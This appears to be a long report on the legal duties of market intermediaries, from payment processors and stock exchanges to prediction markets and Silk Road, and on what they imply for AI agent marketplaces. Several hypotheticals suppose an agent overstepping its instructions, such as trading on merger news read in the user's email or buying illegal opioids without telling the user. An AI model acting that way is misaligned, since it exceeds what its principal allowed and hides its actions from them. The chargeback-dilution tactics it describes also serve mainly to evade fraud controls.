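The licence rules applied to Betfair's exchange even though it did not keep Gibson's stakes, which other customers won. This weakens the objection a marketplace operator could make, that bookmakers deserve stricter rules because they keep what their customers lose, as William Hill did when Calvert lost a bet. The operator would say that a marketplace gains nothing directly when a café overpays for beans, but Betfair's exchange did not keep its customers' losses either.

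An exchange earns more when people bet more. On appeal, Gibson argued that his VIP manager's role was to maintain or increase his betting, The Independent reported. A marketplace that takes 5% of each sale has a similar but much weaker interest. It earns an extra $2 a week from the café's overpayment, which matters only if thousands of agents make the same mistake. A registry that charges a flat fee earns nothing extra, so the profit argument hardly applies to it.

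Profit also can't explain why bookmakers must report match-fixing, since match-fixing costs them money. A more important difference is that Parliament allowed commercial gambling knowing it would seriously harm some customers, and made protecting them a condition of the licence. Buying coffee beans carries no such known danger, and overpaying by $40 a week is less serious than a gambling addiction. Before requiring every marketplace to look for these losses, a legislature would want evidence that agents lose enough money this way to justify the cost.

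## Payment processors and the merchants they serve

US authorities expect companies that process card payments to monitor the merchants they serve, even though taking card payments carries no known danger like that of gambling. When a shopper pays by card online, a payment processor sends the details through the card network to the shopper's bank, which approves the charge. The money reaches the merchant through the merchant's own bank, called the acquirer, and the processor keeps a fee. Many small merchants have no acquirer of their own and instead use a payment facilitator such as Stripe, which runs many merchants' sales through one master account.

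*Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025) explains why the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, pursues processors even when they didn't write the fraudulent advertisement or speak to the victim. Many scammers work abroad, where collecting evidence may require a foreign court's help, and criminals may not fear a civil lawsuit. Suing them one at a time could use up the agency's resources "while hardly making a dent". A processor with a US business is easier to reach. It also has a record of every sale and can stop further sales by closing the merchant's account.

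The same reasoning applies to agents. A fraudulent seller can delete its agent card and publish another within minutes, but it still needs a way to receive payment.

### Knowing, or taking care not to know

The Telemarketing Sales Rule has banned helping certain frauds since the FTC (1995) first issued it. The current text in eCFR's *Telemarketing Sales Rule* bars anyone from giving "substantial assistance or support" to a seller or telemarketer if they know, or "consciously" avoid knowing, that it is breaking specified parts of the rule. These violations include lying about what a product does.

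Conscious avoidance requires more than carelessness. A compliance officer consciously avoids knowledge if she reads 20 complaints about a merchant's fake antivirus software, then decides not to look at the merchant's website because she would have to close the account. If a badly designed email filter kept the complaints from reaching her, her company may be careless, but that alone does not violate this part of the rule. Even so, this standard is much stricter for companies than the intent test in *Cox*.

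The rule covers only sales campaigns that use the telephone and involve more than one interstate call, so it would not apply to two agents that trade by exchanging messages. The FTC would have to rely on the FTC Act, which bans unfair practices by most businesses. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC does not have to prove that the company knew about the injury.

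### First Data and the salesman it hired

The FTC used both laws against First Data, one of the largest US processors, which agreed to settle in May 2020 (Goodwin, 2020). First Data found some of its merchants through outside sales companies, including Chi "Vincent" Ko's First Pay Solutions. According to the FTC, Ko's company approved hundreds of plainly false applications from four scams, one of which charged stolen cards.

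The FTC alleged that First Data had begun to question these accounts by April 2012. In less than a year, First Pay's merchants ran up more than 300,000 chargebacks and about 40% of the excessive-chargeback violations in First Data's wholesale business. In 2014 an executive at Wells Fargo, a bank that worked with First Data, asked why First Data signed up companies like First Pay and warned of trouble with the FTC. The bank dropped First Pay later that year. Visa made First Data pay $18.7 million in restitution.

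First Data then took over First Pay's merchant accounts and hired most of its employees. In January 2017 it made Ko a vice-president.

The settlement required First Data to pay $40 million and undergo three years of outside audits. Ko had to pay $270,373 and may never again process payments for high-risk merchants. Fiserv, which had since bought First Data, said the case concerned a single independent sales company, according to BloombergQuint's *First Data Will Pay $40 Million in FTC Deal Over Consumer Scams*. But having only one company to investigate, and several years to do it, makes First Data's inaction harder to excuse.

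### Paddle and the fake virus warnings

Paddle, a British company that handles payments for software makers, told its payment providers that it was a reseller, and it charged shoppers under its own name. Claiming to be the seller let Paddle give its clients access to the card system. Amazon, by contrast, had denied being the seller to avoid liability for dangerous products. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) rejects Paddle's description of itself. Paddle's clients set the prices and marketed the software, and Paddle's contracts gave it ownership only for a moment at the time of sale.

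One of Paddle's clients, PC Vark, showed people false warnings that their computers had a virus. People who bought its software, for $60 to $118, had to call a number to activate it. The call centre took control of their computers and pressed them to buy more. Paddle processed only the initial software payments, which totalled more than $11 million between April 2017 and January 2019.

In November 2017 a customer told Paddle that she had paid $118.80 for the software and then more than $700 over the phone. Paddle refunded the first amount and said it was investigating, but it kept processing sales for PC Vark over the following months. In 2018 its head of risk told the chief executive and the finance chief that "we know as a fact" that the phone sales caused most of PC Vark's chargebacks. If the FTC's account is right, Paddle knew about the problem rather than deliberately avoiding knowledge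 of it.

Paddle finally moved to close the accounts when its own access to the card networks was at risk. Even then, it arranged to collect a referral fee for passing PC Vark to another processor, and it did not add PC Vark to the databases that processors use to warn one another.

The FTC (2025) announced in June that Paddle would pay $5 million. The money goes to victims of another Paddle client, Restoro-Reimage, which paid $26 million in 2024. Paddle must also screen and monitor its clients and report on their transactions to its payment providers.

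Paddle did not admit the allegations. It says the case involved two of its 6,000 clients, Restoro and Reimage, and that it wishes it had dropped them sooner. It also says the two companies' refund rates were below the industry average and more than 90% of their customers were satisfied. These figures are weak evidence, because someone who believes the software has removed a virus may be satisfied even if there never was one. Paddle's statement doesn't mention PC Vark.

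### Counting chargebacks

A card network can use chargebacks to spot a merchant like PC Vark without knowing anything about computer viruses. Each month, it divides the merchant's chargebacks by its number of payments, and it investigates merchants with a high rate. In 2018 the limit was 1%. PC Vark exceeded it in 16 of 17 months, and at one point its rate was more than 7%.

Visa now counts banks' fraud reports together with disputes. Under a schedule it published in 2025, the limit for a US merchant fell to 1.5% of online card payments in April 2026. The limit applies only to merchants with at least 1,500 disputes and fraud reports in the month, so a shop with 60 disputes on 300 sales, a rate of 20%, is exempt, and its processor has to notice the problem instead.

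Pooling several merchants' payments can hide a much larger fraud. The table shows a month's payments on an imaginary agent marketplace that, like Paddle, charges every buyer under its own name.

| Whose sales | Payments | Disputes and fraud reports | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One dishonest seller | 50,000 | 2,000 | 4.0% |
| All other sellers | 950,000 | 3,800 | 0.4% |
| The marketplace's pooled account | 1,000,000 | 5,800 | 0.58% |

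The dishonest seller would be far over Visa's limit if it had its own account, but the pooled account is well under it. Paddle's chief executive told his board in July 2018 that the company could "absorb the higher chargeback rate" because card companies looked at the total. According to the FTC, Paddle also paid for early warnings of disputes so that it could refund shoppers before the network counted a chargeback. This helped the shoppers who complained, but the seller could keep charging others.

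A seller can also lower its rate by adding harmless payments. The FTC's *Complaint* (2023) against Chargebacks911, a company that helps merchants fight disputes, accuses it of offering a service that ran tiny transactions through clients' accounts for this purpose. If the dishonest seller in the table made 100,000 extra payments of a few cents each, its rate would fall from 4% to 1.33%, below the limit. Agents could make such purchases very cheaply, and the purchases would look much like the small payments agents make for data.

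A marketplace that pools payments may therefore be the only company able to see each seller's chargeback rate. If its agents pay through x402, there are no chargebacks, and the operator would have to collect complaints some other way. Chargebacks also depend on somebody noticing a loss, so they would not reveal that the café owner overpaid for coffee beans.

### Visa and Pornhub

Card networks are a step further from the merchant than processors are. Serena Fleites's lawsuit against Visa and MindGeek, then the owner of Pornhub, tests how much that distance protects them. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Visa's Motion to Dismiss* (2022) recounts her allegations that, when she was 13, her boyfriend pressured her into making a sexually explicit video and posted it on Pornhub without her consent. She also alleges that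 MindGeek took weeks to remove it and that other people uploaded it again.

Fleites alleges that Visa knew MindGeek was making money from videos of children and agreed to keep processing its payments, not that Visa posted anything itself. PayPal had publicly dropped MindGeek in 2019, and campaigners had written to Visa about the problem. Visa replied that "a neutral stance under the law" was vital to commerce.

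Visa suspended MindGeek in December 2020 after a *New York Times* article about such videos. MindGeek then took down more than 10 million unverified videos, over 80% of its content. The suspension suggests that Visa had more influence over what Pornhub showed than a neutral conduit would, though it doesn't prove what Visa knew beforehand.

Visa argued that other people had caused Fleites's injuries. In July 2022 Judge Cormac Carney rejected this argument because her case concerned the money MindGeek made from the videos after someone had posted them. He dismissed the claim that Visa had directly benefited from trafficking but kept the claim that it had conspired with MindGeek, according to the CSE Institute's *Judge Refuses to Dismiss Visa as a Defendant in Suit Against Pornhub* (2022). American Banker's *Visa must face claims it profited from Pornhub video of child* reported that Visa had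 warned of upheaval in its industry if the suit continued. Carney answered that Visa was being asked only to stop serving a company it allegedly knew was committing crimes, not to police billions of transactions.

Another judge, Wesley Hsu, took over the case and dismissed all the claims against Visa in September 2025, but allowed the plaintiff to amend some of them. Buchalter's *Fleites v. Visa Inc* (2025) explains that continuing to serve a customer after warnings was not enough to establish a conspiracy. The plaintiff had to show that Visa knew of an unlawful aim, agreed to it and intended to further it.

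On July 9, 2026, Hsu let the amended complaint's federal trafficking conspiracy claim proceed because it now alleged that Visa had given MindGeek preferential treatment, according to the Daily Journal's *Visa must face trafficking conspiracy claims over Pornhub payments*. Michael Bowe, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, told Payments Dive that Visa had excused MindGeek from its merchant standards because of the volume of its transactions. Hsu also allowed a claim under California's unfair competition law but permanently dismissed a separate civil conspiracy claim. He had to assume that the allegations were true, and no court has yet decided whether they are.

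Eleven days later Hsu dismissed the claims against a group of MindGeek's lenders. The lenders had allegedly charged more than 20% interest and received regular reports on the business. But according to the *Order Granting CB Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2026), the plaintiffs did not identify any report or message that would have told the lenders about the alleged conspiracy. The conspiracy claim required actual knowledge, so it wasn't enough that careful lenders would have known.

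The two rulings make it risky for payment firms to give agent marketplaces special treatment. A firm that applies its usual checks to everyone can compare itself to Twitter, which treated ISIS like any other user. That comparison is much harder to make if the firm waives those checks for a marketplace because the marketplace's agents make millions of purchases.

### Britain's rule on tricked customers

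The US cases depend largely on what a company knew. Since October 7, 2024, Britain has required banks and other payment firms to refund many customers whom fraudsters trick into sending a bank transfer, whether or not the firm did anything wrong. The Payment Systems Regulator set the maximum at £85,000 per claim. The customer's bank pays the refund and recovers half from the firm that received the money.

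If the wedding couple sent £900 to a chair-hire company that didn't exist, their bank could deduct the maximum of £100 and refund £800. The firm that held the fraudster's account would then owe the bank £400. Before the rule, that firm would usually have lost little, although only it could have refused to open the account.

The bank can reject a claim if the customer took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning without good reason. Neither the negligence exception nor the £100 deduction applies to customers whose vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves. Customers have 13 months to claim. The rule covers transfers within the UK by consumers, very small businesses and small charities. It doesn't cover card or crypto payments, or disputes with a genuine seller over poor goods.

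The rule requires no finding of fault because it is meant to refund the customer quickly and give both firms a reason to prevent the next fraud. A bank normally has five business days to pay, though it can take more time to investigate. An inquiry into what each firm knew would take far longer and could cost more than many of the refunds. The bank also cannot argue, as William Hill did against Calvert, that the customer would have lost the money anyway.

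The regulator reported that firms had returned about £112 million by the end of June 2025, or 88% of the money lost in claims the rule covered. This is good evidence that victims are getting their money back, but not that fraud has fallen. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reported fewer cases of such scams in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, but higher losses. Banks also object that social networks, where many of these scams begin, contribute nothing to the refunds.

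The rule covers people who are tricked into paying, so it is less clear what happens when a fraudster deceives an agent. If the couple's agent chose the false hire company and sent the transfer while they slept, their bank could argue that nobody had deceived the couple themselves. If the agent merely booked the wrong day with an honest company, there would be no fraud and no refund.

### Dropping lawful customers

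The main objection to making payment firms liable is that they will refuse lawful customers to protect themselves. Suppose a processor earns $1,200 a year from each small merchant in some line of business, and one merchant in 100 is fraudulent and costs the processor $150,000 in refunds and penalties. The average cost is $1,500 per merchant, so the processor loses money on the group. Unless it can identify the fraudulent merchant cheaply, it will do better to reject all 100, including the 99 honest ones.

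Critics say this happened under Operation Choke Point, which the US Justice Department began in 2013. The department subpoenaed more than 50 banks and processors to find those helping fraudulent merchants, with a particular focus on payday lenders, which make short-term, expensive loans. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, had earlier published a list of merchant types it associated with higher risk, which included both firearms dealers and Ponzi schemes.

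A Republican-led House committee concluded in 2014 that the operation's real aim was to cut off lawful businesses the government disliked. The FDIC withdrew its list that year. In 2015 the agency's inspector general found that it played an inconsequential part in the operation and did not use the list to target banks, but that the list gave banks the impression that the agency discouraged them from serving those businesses. The Justice Department had ended the operation by August 2017 and called it misguided. Both accounts may be partly right, because a bank that wants to avoid trouble may drop a customer without being ordered to if it believes its regulator would approve.

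US policy has since turned against "debanking", which means refusing financial services to lawful customers because of their views or line of business. President Trump issued an executive order against it in August 2025. That December, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another bank regulator, reported that between 2020 and 2023 the nine largest national banks had restricted services to industries such as firearms, oil and crypto or required extra reviews for them. This is evidence that banks treated whole industries differently, but it doesn't establish that they did so for fear of liability, since some cited their own environmental policies. American Banker's *FTC warns payment giants against political debanking* reports that the banks have blamed regulation for decisions to drop customers.

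By late March 2026, nine months after praising the Paddle settlement, Ferguson had written to PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard about debanking. The FTC warned them that dropping customers in ways that break their own terms or customers' reasonable expectations could violate the FTC Act. The letters relied on publicly reported examples, not on an FTC investigation.

The FTC can now take action against a processor for keeping a merchant or for dropping one. A processor can satisfy both demands by acting on evidence about the particular merchant. First Data and Paddle had years of complaints and chargebacks about specific clients, and could have dealt with them without rejecting an entire industry. But the Paddle settlement permanently bars the company from serving any tech-support merchants that use telemarketing, even honest ones.

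This kind of caution would especially affect new sellers on an agent marketplace, because they have no sales history to weigh against a suspicion. A rule that penalises a payment firm for ignoring complaints gives it little reason to refuse a seller nobody has complained about. Under a rule like Britain's, the firm can owe money for a seller's first fraud, so it has a stronger reason to refuse new sellers or hold their payments until they have delivered.

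## Stock exchanges and their duty to police trading

A US stock exchange must regulate the firms that trade on it, a much broader duty than a payment processor's. It writes rules for them, watches their trading and punishes those that break the rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, supervises the exchange. Exchanges had disciplined their members long before the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 made this a legal duty.

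Congress wanted to protect people who never trade as well as those who do. According to PolicyRisk's summary of section 2 of the Act, prices set on an exchange affect taxes and the value of loan collateral across the country, and manipulation can harm banks and credit. A couple overpaying for wedding chairs has no such effect. This rationale would apply better to an agent marketplace if thousands of cafés and lenders relied on its coffee prices.

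### What sections 6 and 19 require

Under section 6, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, an exchange may register only if it can enforce the law and its own rules against its members. Those rules must aim to prevent fraud and manipulation. Only registered brokers and dealers can be members, so an ordinary investor has to trade through one. The exchange may refuse a broker that lacks the money, training or systems to trade safely, and may insist on examining a broker's books.

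Section 19 requires exchanges to enforce the rules against their members. If an exchange fails to do so without a reasonable justification or excuse, the SEC can censure it, limit its business, suspend it for up to 12 months or revoke its registration (U.S. Code). The SEC does not have to wait for an injured investor to sue.

Exchanges use software to find suspicious patterns in orders and trades. In spoofing, for example, a trader places large orders to buy a stock, sells when the price rises, and cancels the buy orders before anyone can fill them. One cancelled order doesn't prove spoofing, but a trader who repeats the sequence 300 times in a week will find it hard to explain. When the software flags such a pattern, an analyst asks the member firm for its records and the customer's name. Many exchanges pay the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's own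 regulator, to do some of this work. A spoofer can also spread orders over several exchanges, so in 2012 the SEC told the exchanges and FINRA to build a shared record of orders, the Consolidated Audit Trail.

An exchange must normally bring specific charges, hear the defence and explain its decision before it disciplines a member. Penalties range from censure to expulsion. The member can ask the SEC to review the decision, and the SEC can reduce an excessive penalty. US marketplaces generally don't have to give such a hearing to sellers they ban. If agent marketplaces had a legal duty to expel suspicious sellers, they would expel more honest sellers by mistake, and those sellers would need some way to challenge the decision.

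### Where an exchange's immunity ends

Investors can't sue an exchange for damages over how it regulates its members. Courts give it absolute immunity because it is doing work the SEC would otherwise do, and officials could hardly regulate if every decision led to a lawsuit. In a 2007 case, investors alleged that the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had let trading firms on its floor cheat, knowingly accepted doctored reports from them and warned them of coming investigations. The court held the exchange immune even from these claims because they concerned its supervision of members.

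In 2014 the city of Providence, Rhode Island, and other investors sued seven exchanges, including the NYSE, Nasdaq and BATS. They alleged that the exchanges had rigged the market in favor of high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. The exchanges sold these firms detailed data feeds and space for their servers close to the exchanges' own. They also offered special order types, some of which allegedly stayed hidden until a stock reached a certain price and then jumped ahead of other investors' orders. According to the investors, the firms could detect a large purchase on its way, buy the shares first and resell them at a higher price.

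A trial judge held that the exchanges were immune from claims about the data feeds and order types, but not about the server space. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2017) rejected immunity for all three, because an exchange that sells products to traders is running its business rather than overseeing its members. The exchanges also argued that they had at most helped the fast firms, and private investors can't sue for aiding and abetting under the main securities fraud provision. The court replied that the investors accused the exchanges of taking part in the fraud themselves.

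Losing immunity did not make the exchanges liable. In March 2022 the trial judge dismissed the case because the investors could not prove that the exchanges' actions had harmed them (Insurance Journal, *Judge Dismisses Case Over High-Frequency Trading Led by Providence, Boston Pension*, 2022). The investors appealed the next month (FX News Group, *Institutional investors challenge major stock exchanges’ win in HFT case*, 2022).

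An agent marketplace doesn't gain immunity by writing and enforcing rules for its users, because no statute has given it a regulator's powers. If a statute did, the Providence ruling suggests that the operator would be immune when deciding whether to suspend a seller's agent, but not when selling some buyers' agents an earlier look at offers. Under that immunity, a café owner who lost money because the operator ignored a warning could not claim damages, much like the British gamblers whose bookmakers answered only to the regulator. Markets Media's *Appeal Court Dents SRO Immunity Claim* (2017) says immunity has been a sore point with many traders and investors since exchanges began turning into profit-making companies.

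### The flash crash and Knight Capital

Stock markets are the closest precedent for agents that trade faster than people can react. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell almost 1,000 points below its previous close, then recovered most of the loss the same day.

The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and similar contracts, published a joint staff report that September. It traced the start of the fall to one investment firm's program, which began at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 stock index, worth about $4.1 billion. Futures let investors bet on or insure against later prices. The firm had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and resold them,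 largely to one another. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but together bought only about 200 more than they sold. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in these futures for five seconds. Their prices stopped falling and then began to recover. But many individual stocks kept falling because the firms that normally traded them had withdrawn. For some stocks, the only offers left were placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, and shares in the consulting company Accenture sold for one cent.

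The crash could happen without any program malfunctioning. The selling program followed its instructions and, as far as investigators could tell, so did most of the others. In 2015 prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with spoofing the same futures contract, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year, but economists disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash. A court dividing blame among several companies' agents would have the same difficulty working out how much each one contributed, even with good records.

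Knight Capital's loss in 2012 was caused by a software failure. Knight, one of the largest US stock-trading firms, had updated its order-routing system for a new NYSE programme. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, which still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on that function. When the market opened on August 1, the setting activated the old function on the eighth server, which kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled.

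Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then, 212 customer orders had produced about four million trades in 154 stocks. Engineers had made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which then ran the old function too. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. One internal account had a $2 million position limit, but exceeding it did not stop the orders. Knight lost more than $460 million and needed a rescue by investors within days. In October 2013 it agreed to pay the SEC a $12 million penalty. The SEC took no such action against the exchanges for matching Knight's orders.

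### Who has to stop a bad order

The SEC penalised Knight under Rule 15c3-5, which it had adopted in November 2010. The rule requires the broker that gives access to the exchange to check orders. The exchanges are responsible for other controls.

| Control | What it is meant to stop | Who must apply it in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before an order reaches the market | Orders above a credit, price or size limit | The broker that provides access |
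| Price bands | Trades far from a stock's recent price | Exchanges and other trading venues |
| Trading pauses | A sudden fall or rise that feeds on itself | The exchange that lists the stock declares the pause, and every venue must obey |
| Cancelling clearly erroneous trades | Losses and gains from a plainly wrong price | The exchange where the trade took place, under its own rules |
| Surveillance and discipline | Manipulation and other rule-breaking by members | The exchange, often with FINRA's help |

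Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without checking them. A broker must now keep control of the checks, even if the customer is a sophisticated trading firm that runs its own. It must also limit the total exposure, which matters because thousands of orders can each be reasonable and still add up to a very large loss. An agent caught in a loop can run up losses in the same way by repeatedly buying the same weather forecast. The company that supplies its wallet could stop it with a daily limit, without judging whether any one forecast was worth buying.

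Price bands came after the flash crash. For most large companies' shares, trades normally can't take place at prices more than 5% above or below the average of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes on every exchange. A separate rule halts the whole market for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, as it did four times in March 2020.

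Cancelling trades takes money from one trader to protect another, so the choice of threshold matters. After the flash crash, the exchanges and FINRA cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m. Someone who had sold at 59% below the 2:40 price got no relief. The exchanges chose the 60% threshold that evening, and the SEC later approved rules that set thresholds in advance. Under the new rules, the NYSE cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved by 30% or more. Its trades in other stocks stood, which protected traders who had dealt with Knight in good faith.

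### European rules on suspicious trading

The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since July 2016, requires anyone who runs a trading venue to have systems to prevent and detect insider dealing and market manipulation. The venue must report suspicious orders and trades to the national regulator without delay. Brokers must also detect and report them, so neither can rely on the other to do it. Each must report a reasonable suspicion even if it can't prove abuse. American exchanges also refer cases to the SEC, but sections 6 and 19 of the Securities Exchange Act focus on disciplining members rather than reporting every suspicion.

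European law also gives trading venues some of the duties that Rule 15c3-5 gives American brokers. A venue must be able to reject orders above its price and volume limits, and must require members to test their trading algorithms. Members must mark orders that came from an algorithm and identify the algorithm and the person responsible for it. An agent marketplace could ask for similar labels. If an agent from one provider repeatedly made the same costly mistake for hundreds of buyers, the operator could use the labels to suspend that version of the agent without closing the buyers' accounts.

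### What regulators ask of Kalshi and Polymarket

Prediction markets are newer exchanges where people trade contracts that pay out if a given event happens. Kalshi is registered with the CFTC. Polymarket built its business on an offshore market that uses cryptocurrency, and bought a CFTC-registered exchange in 2025 to return to the United States. Registered prediction markets are self-regulatory organisations that must oversee trading, as Gibson Dunn's *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users* explains.

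Registered exchanges listed about five event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, but about 1,600 in 2025, according to Milbank's *CFTC Issues Parallel Actions On Prediction Markets* (2026). In March 2026 CFTC staff reminded exchanges that they are the "front-line regulators" of their markets and must monitor all trading in real time. The guidance created no new duties, but it encouraged exchanges to share information with sports integrity bodies, as bookmakers already do when they report suspicious bets.

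An exchange's duty starts before anyone trades, because it may list only contracts that are not easy to manipulate. The staff singled out contracts that depend on one person or a small group, such as a bet on whether a player will be injured. The CFTC has also warned operators about bets on whether someone will say a certain word (Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*). The speaker can easily decide the outcome of such a bet. Agent marketplaces face a similar choice when they decide whether to offer sellers bonuses for good reviews, since a seller may be able to create extra agents to write them.

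Insider trading is harder to define in commodity and prediction markets than in the stock market. An oil company may trade oil contracts using what it knows about its own tankers, and regulators want prices to reflect that knowledge. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that under the CFTC's main anti-fraud rule, trading on private information is generally illegal only if the trader deceptively obtained or used it in breach of a duty to its source. Some platforms therefore ban more than the government can prosecute. In February 2026 the CFTC publicised two cases in which Kalshi had fined and suspended its own users. One was a political candidate who traded contracts about his own campaign, and the other was a video editor who traded contracts about the YouTube channel he worked for.

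Such cases depend on knowing who the trader is and where they work. In January 2026 an account on Polymarket's offshore market made more than $400,000 by betting that Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela, shortly before US forces captured him. The blockchain publicly showed the bets but not who had placed them. Polymarket has since added safeguards against insider trading (The Block's *CFTC unveils sweeping rule proposal for fast-growing prediction markets*), and PYMNTS reported that Kalshi planned to make some users disclose their employers.

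On November 23 the CFTC announced a final rule on reporting data about event contracts (Crowdfund Insider, *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts*, 2026). The rule requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities, and the new reporting starts on January 29, 2027 (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026). The SEC is also watching prediction markets for insider trading, partly because some contracts concern company earnings (Stephanie, *SEC eyes enforcement action over prediction market insider trading*, 2026). On December 4 the CFTC approved another rule, which covers when contracts about activities such as war or gaming are against the public interest (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026).

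An exchange will learn less from identity checks when an agent makes the trade. An agent with access to its user's work email could read about an unannounced merger and trade on it, even though the user had only asked it to invest some savings. The exchange would know the user's name and employer, but it would need the agent's log to find out what the agent had read and whether the user knew.

### Few members and identical shares

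A stock exchange usually has at most a few hundred members. Each has a licence it could lose and money to pay a penalty, so members take the threat of expulsion seriously. Expelling a seller from an open agent market may achieve little if the seller can return the same day with a new key. ClawHub, for example, asked publishers for little more than a GitHub account.

A marketplace could copy the exchanges and admit only agents whose providers vouch for them. The provider would then have a broker's duties to know its customer, set spending limits and stop an agent that runs out of control. American Express already limits the cover it promises to registered agents. But people who run their own OpenClaw agents have no separate provider to vouch for them, and a small business might have to pay one before it could sell anything. The same restriction is acceptable in stock markets because few people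 need to trade on an exchange directly.

The products differ too. One Accenture share is the same as another, so a price of one cent is obviously wrong. In the wedding example, a 5% price band around the $900 Friday price would block the $1,000 Saturday offer, even though that offer is reasonable. Bands could work for standard goods such as computing time or a common grade of coffee beans, but they would be almost useless for a research report written for one buyer.

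A trading pause works in the stock market because every exchange has to observe it. During the flash crash, the NYSE's system slowed trading in many stocks while other exchanges carried on, and some in the industry said this made the fall worse. If one agent marketplace paused trading in computing time, buyers' agents could switch to another within seconds. The circuit breakers that some researchers propose for agent economies would therefore require many operators to stop trading at the same time.

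Exchanges can also cancel trades because money and shares usually don't change hands until the next business day. An x402 payment is final within seconds, and a buyer who has received a data file can't really give it back. To be able to cancel trades, a marketplace would have to hold payments in escrow for a while, which honest sellers would dislike.

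## Silk Road and Tornado Cash, a market operator and a protocol author on trial

Someone who runs a market for criminals risks prison, whereas a stock exchange that polices its traders badly risks a penalty from its regulator. Ross Ulbricht ran Silk Road, a website where people mainly traded illegal drugs between 2011 and 2013, and argued that he had only provided a platform. Roman Storm, one of three founders of the crypto protocol Tornado Cash, had a stronger version of this argument, because nobody could switch off the core of the software he helped create.

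### How Silk Road worked

People could reach Silk Road only through Tor, a network that hides users' internet addresses, and could pay only in bitcoin. *Traveling the Silk Road* (Christin, 2012) compares the site to eBay because outside sellers supplied the goods. A buyer paid Silk Road, which held the money in escrow while the seller posted the package. When the package arrived, the buyer released the money and rated the seller from one to five.

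Silk Road expelled sellers who avoided escrow. Only sellers with more than 35 successful sales and over a month of activity could ask for payment before delivery. Sellers could offer drugs and fake driving licences, but not stolen credit cards, counterfeit money or assassinations. Many of these rules would protect customers in a lawful market, but here they also helped drug dealers find buyers, who could hardly go to the police if a package never came.

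Christin estimated from buyers' ratings that sellers took in about $1.2 million a month in 2012, of which the operators kept about $92,000 in commission.

### Ulbricht's comparison with eBay

Prosecutors charged Ulbricht with conspiring to traffic drugs, among other crimes. A conspiracy requires at least two people to agree to commit a crime, and Ulbricht had never dealt directly with most of the site's users. His lawyers compared him to eBay and to a landlord whose tenants sell drugs. In July 2014, Judge Katherine Forrest of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York rejected both comparisons in *United States of America v. Ross William Ulbricht*.

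Forrest accepted that people who run a site intended for lawful trade, like eBay, are unlikely to be conspirators when some users break the law. But the prosecutors alleged that Ulbricht had designed Silk Road for unlawful trade. Forrest likened him to a builder who puts secret exits and hiding places for drugs and cash into a dealer's "dream house". Ulbricht also took a commission on every sale, set the rules, and could have closed the site at any time.

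Using software to handle the sales did not help Ulbricht's defense. Forrest treated the site as a standing offer to drug dealers, who could accept it by signing up. She wrote that if an automated telephone line invited callers to press "1" to join in drug trafficking, pressing it would be powerful evidence of agreement. She also held that Section 230's protection for websites did not extend to intentional crimes like these.

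An operator who set out to build a drug market for agents, as the creator of Molt Road at first appeared to do, could not escape this reasoning by blaming the agents. But Forrest's reasoning depends on people behind each trade choosing to use the software. Suppose a user asks an agent to find something for back pain, and the agent buys illegal opioids without telling her. She has not agreed to commit a crime, and the agent is not a person who can conspire. If a human dealer is selling the pills, the operator can still have conspired with the dealer. If the seller is also an agent, and its principal doesn't know about the sale, prosecutors would have to find another human conspirator or charge the operator with a crime that one person can commit alone.

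### The verdict, the appeal and the pardon

Federal agents arrested Ulbricht in a San Francisco library while he was logged in to Silk Road as its administrator. His laptop held the site's accounts, a journal about the site, and thousands of pages of chats with staff. At trial he admitted creating Silk Road but claimed he had sold it in 2011 and that the new owner had lured him back to take the blame. In February 2015 the jury took about three and a half hours to convict him on all seven counts, which covered drugs, hacking, false identity documents and money laundering.

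At sentencing, Ulbricht's lawyers argued that the site had made drug use safer because ratings helped buyers avoid bad sellers and a doctor gave advice in the forum. Judge Forrest described the doctor's work as "enabling." She sentenced Ulbricht to life in prison after also considering deaths linked to drugs from the site and finding that he had paid for five murders, though there is no evidence that anyone carried them out.

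Ulbricht also had to forfeit $183,961,921, according to the DEA's *Ross Ulbricht, A/k/a “Dread Pirate Roberts,” Sentenced In Manhattan Federal Court* (2015). That was close to the government's estimate of all the drug sales on Silk Road, and far more than the roughly $13 million he earned in commissions.

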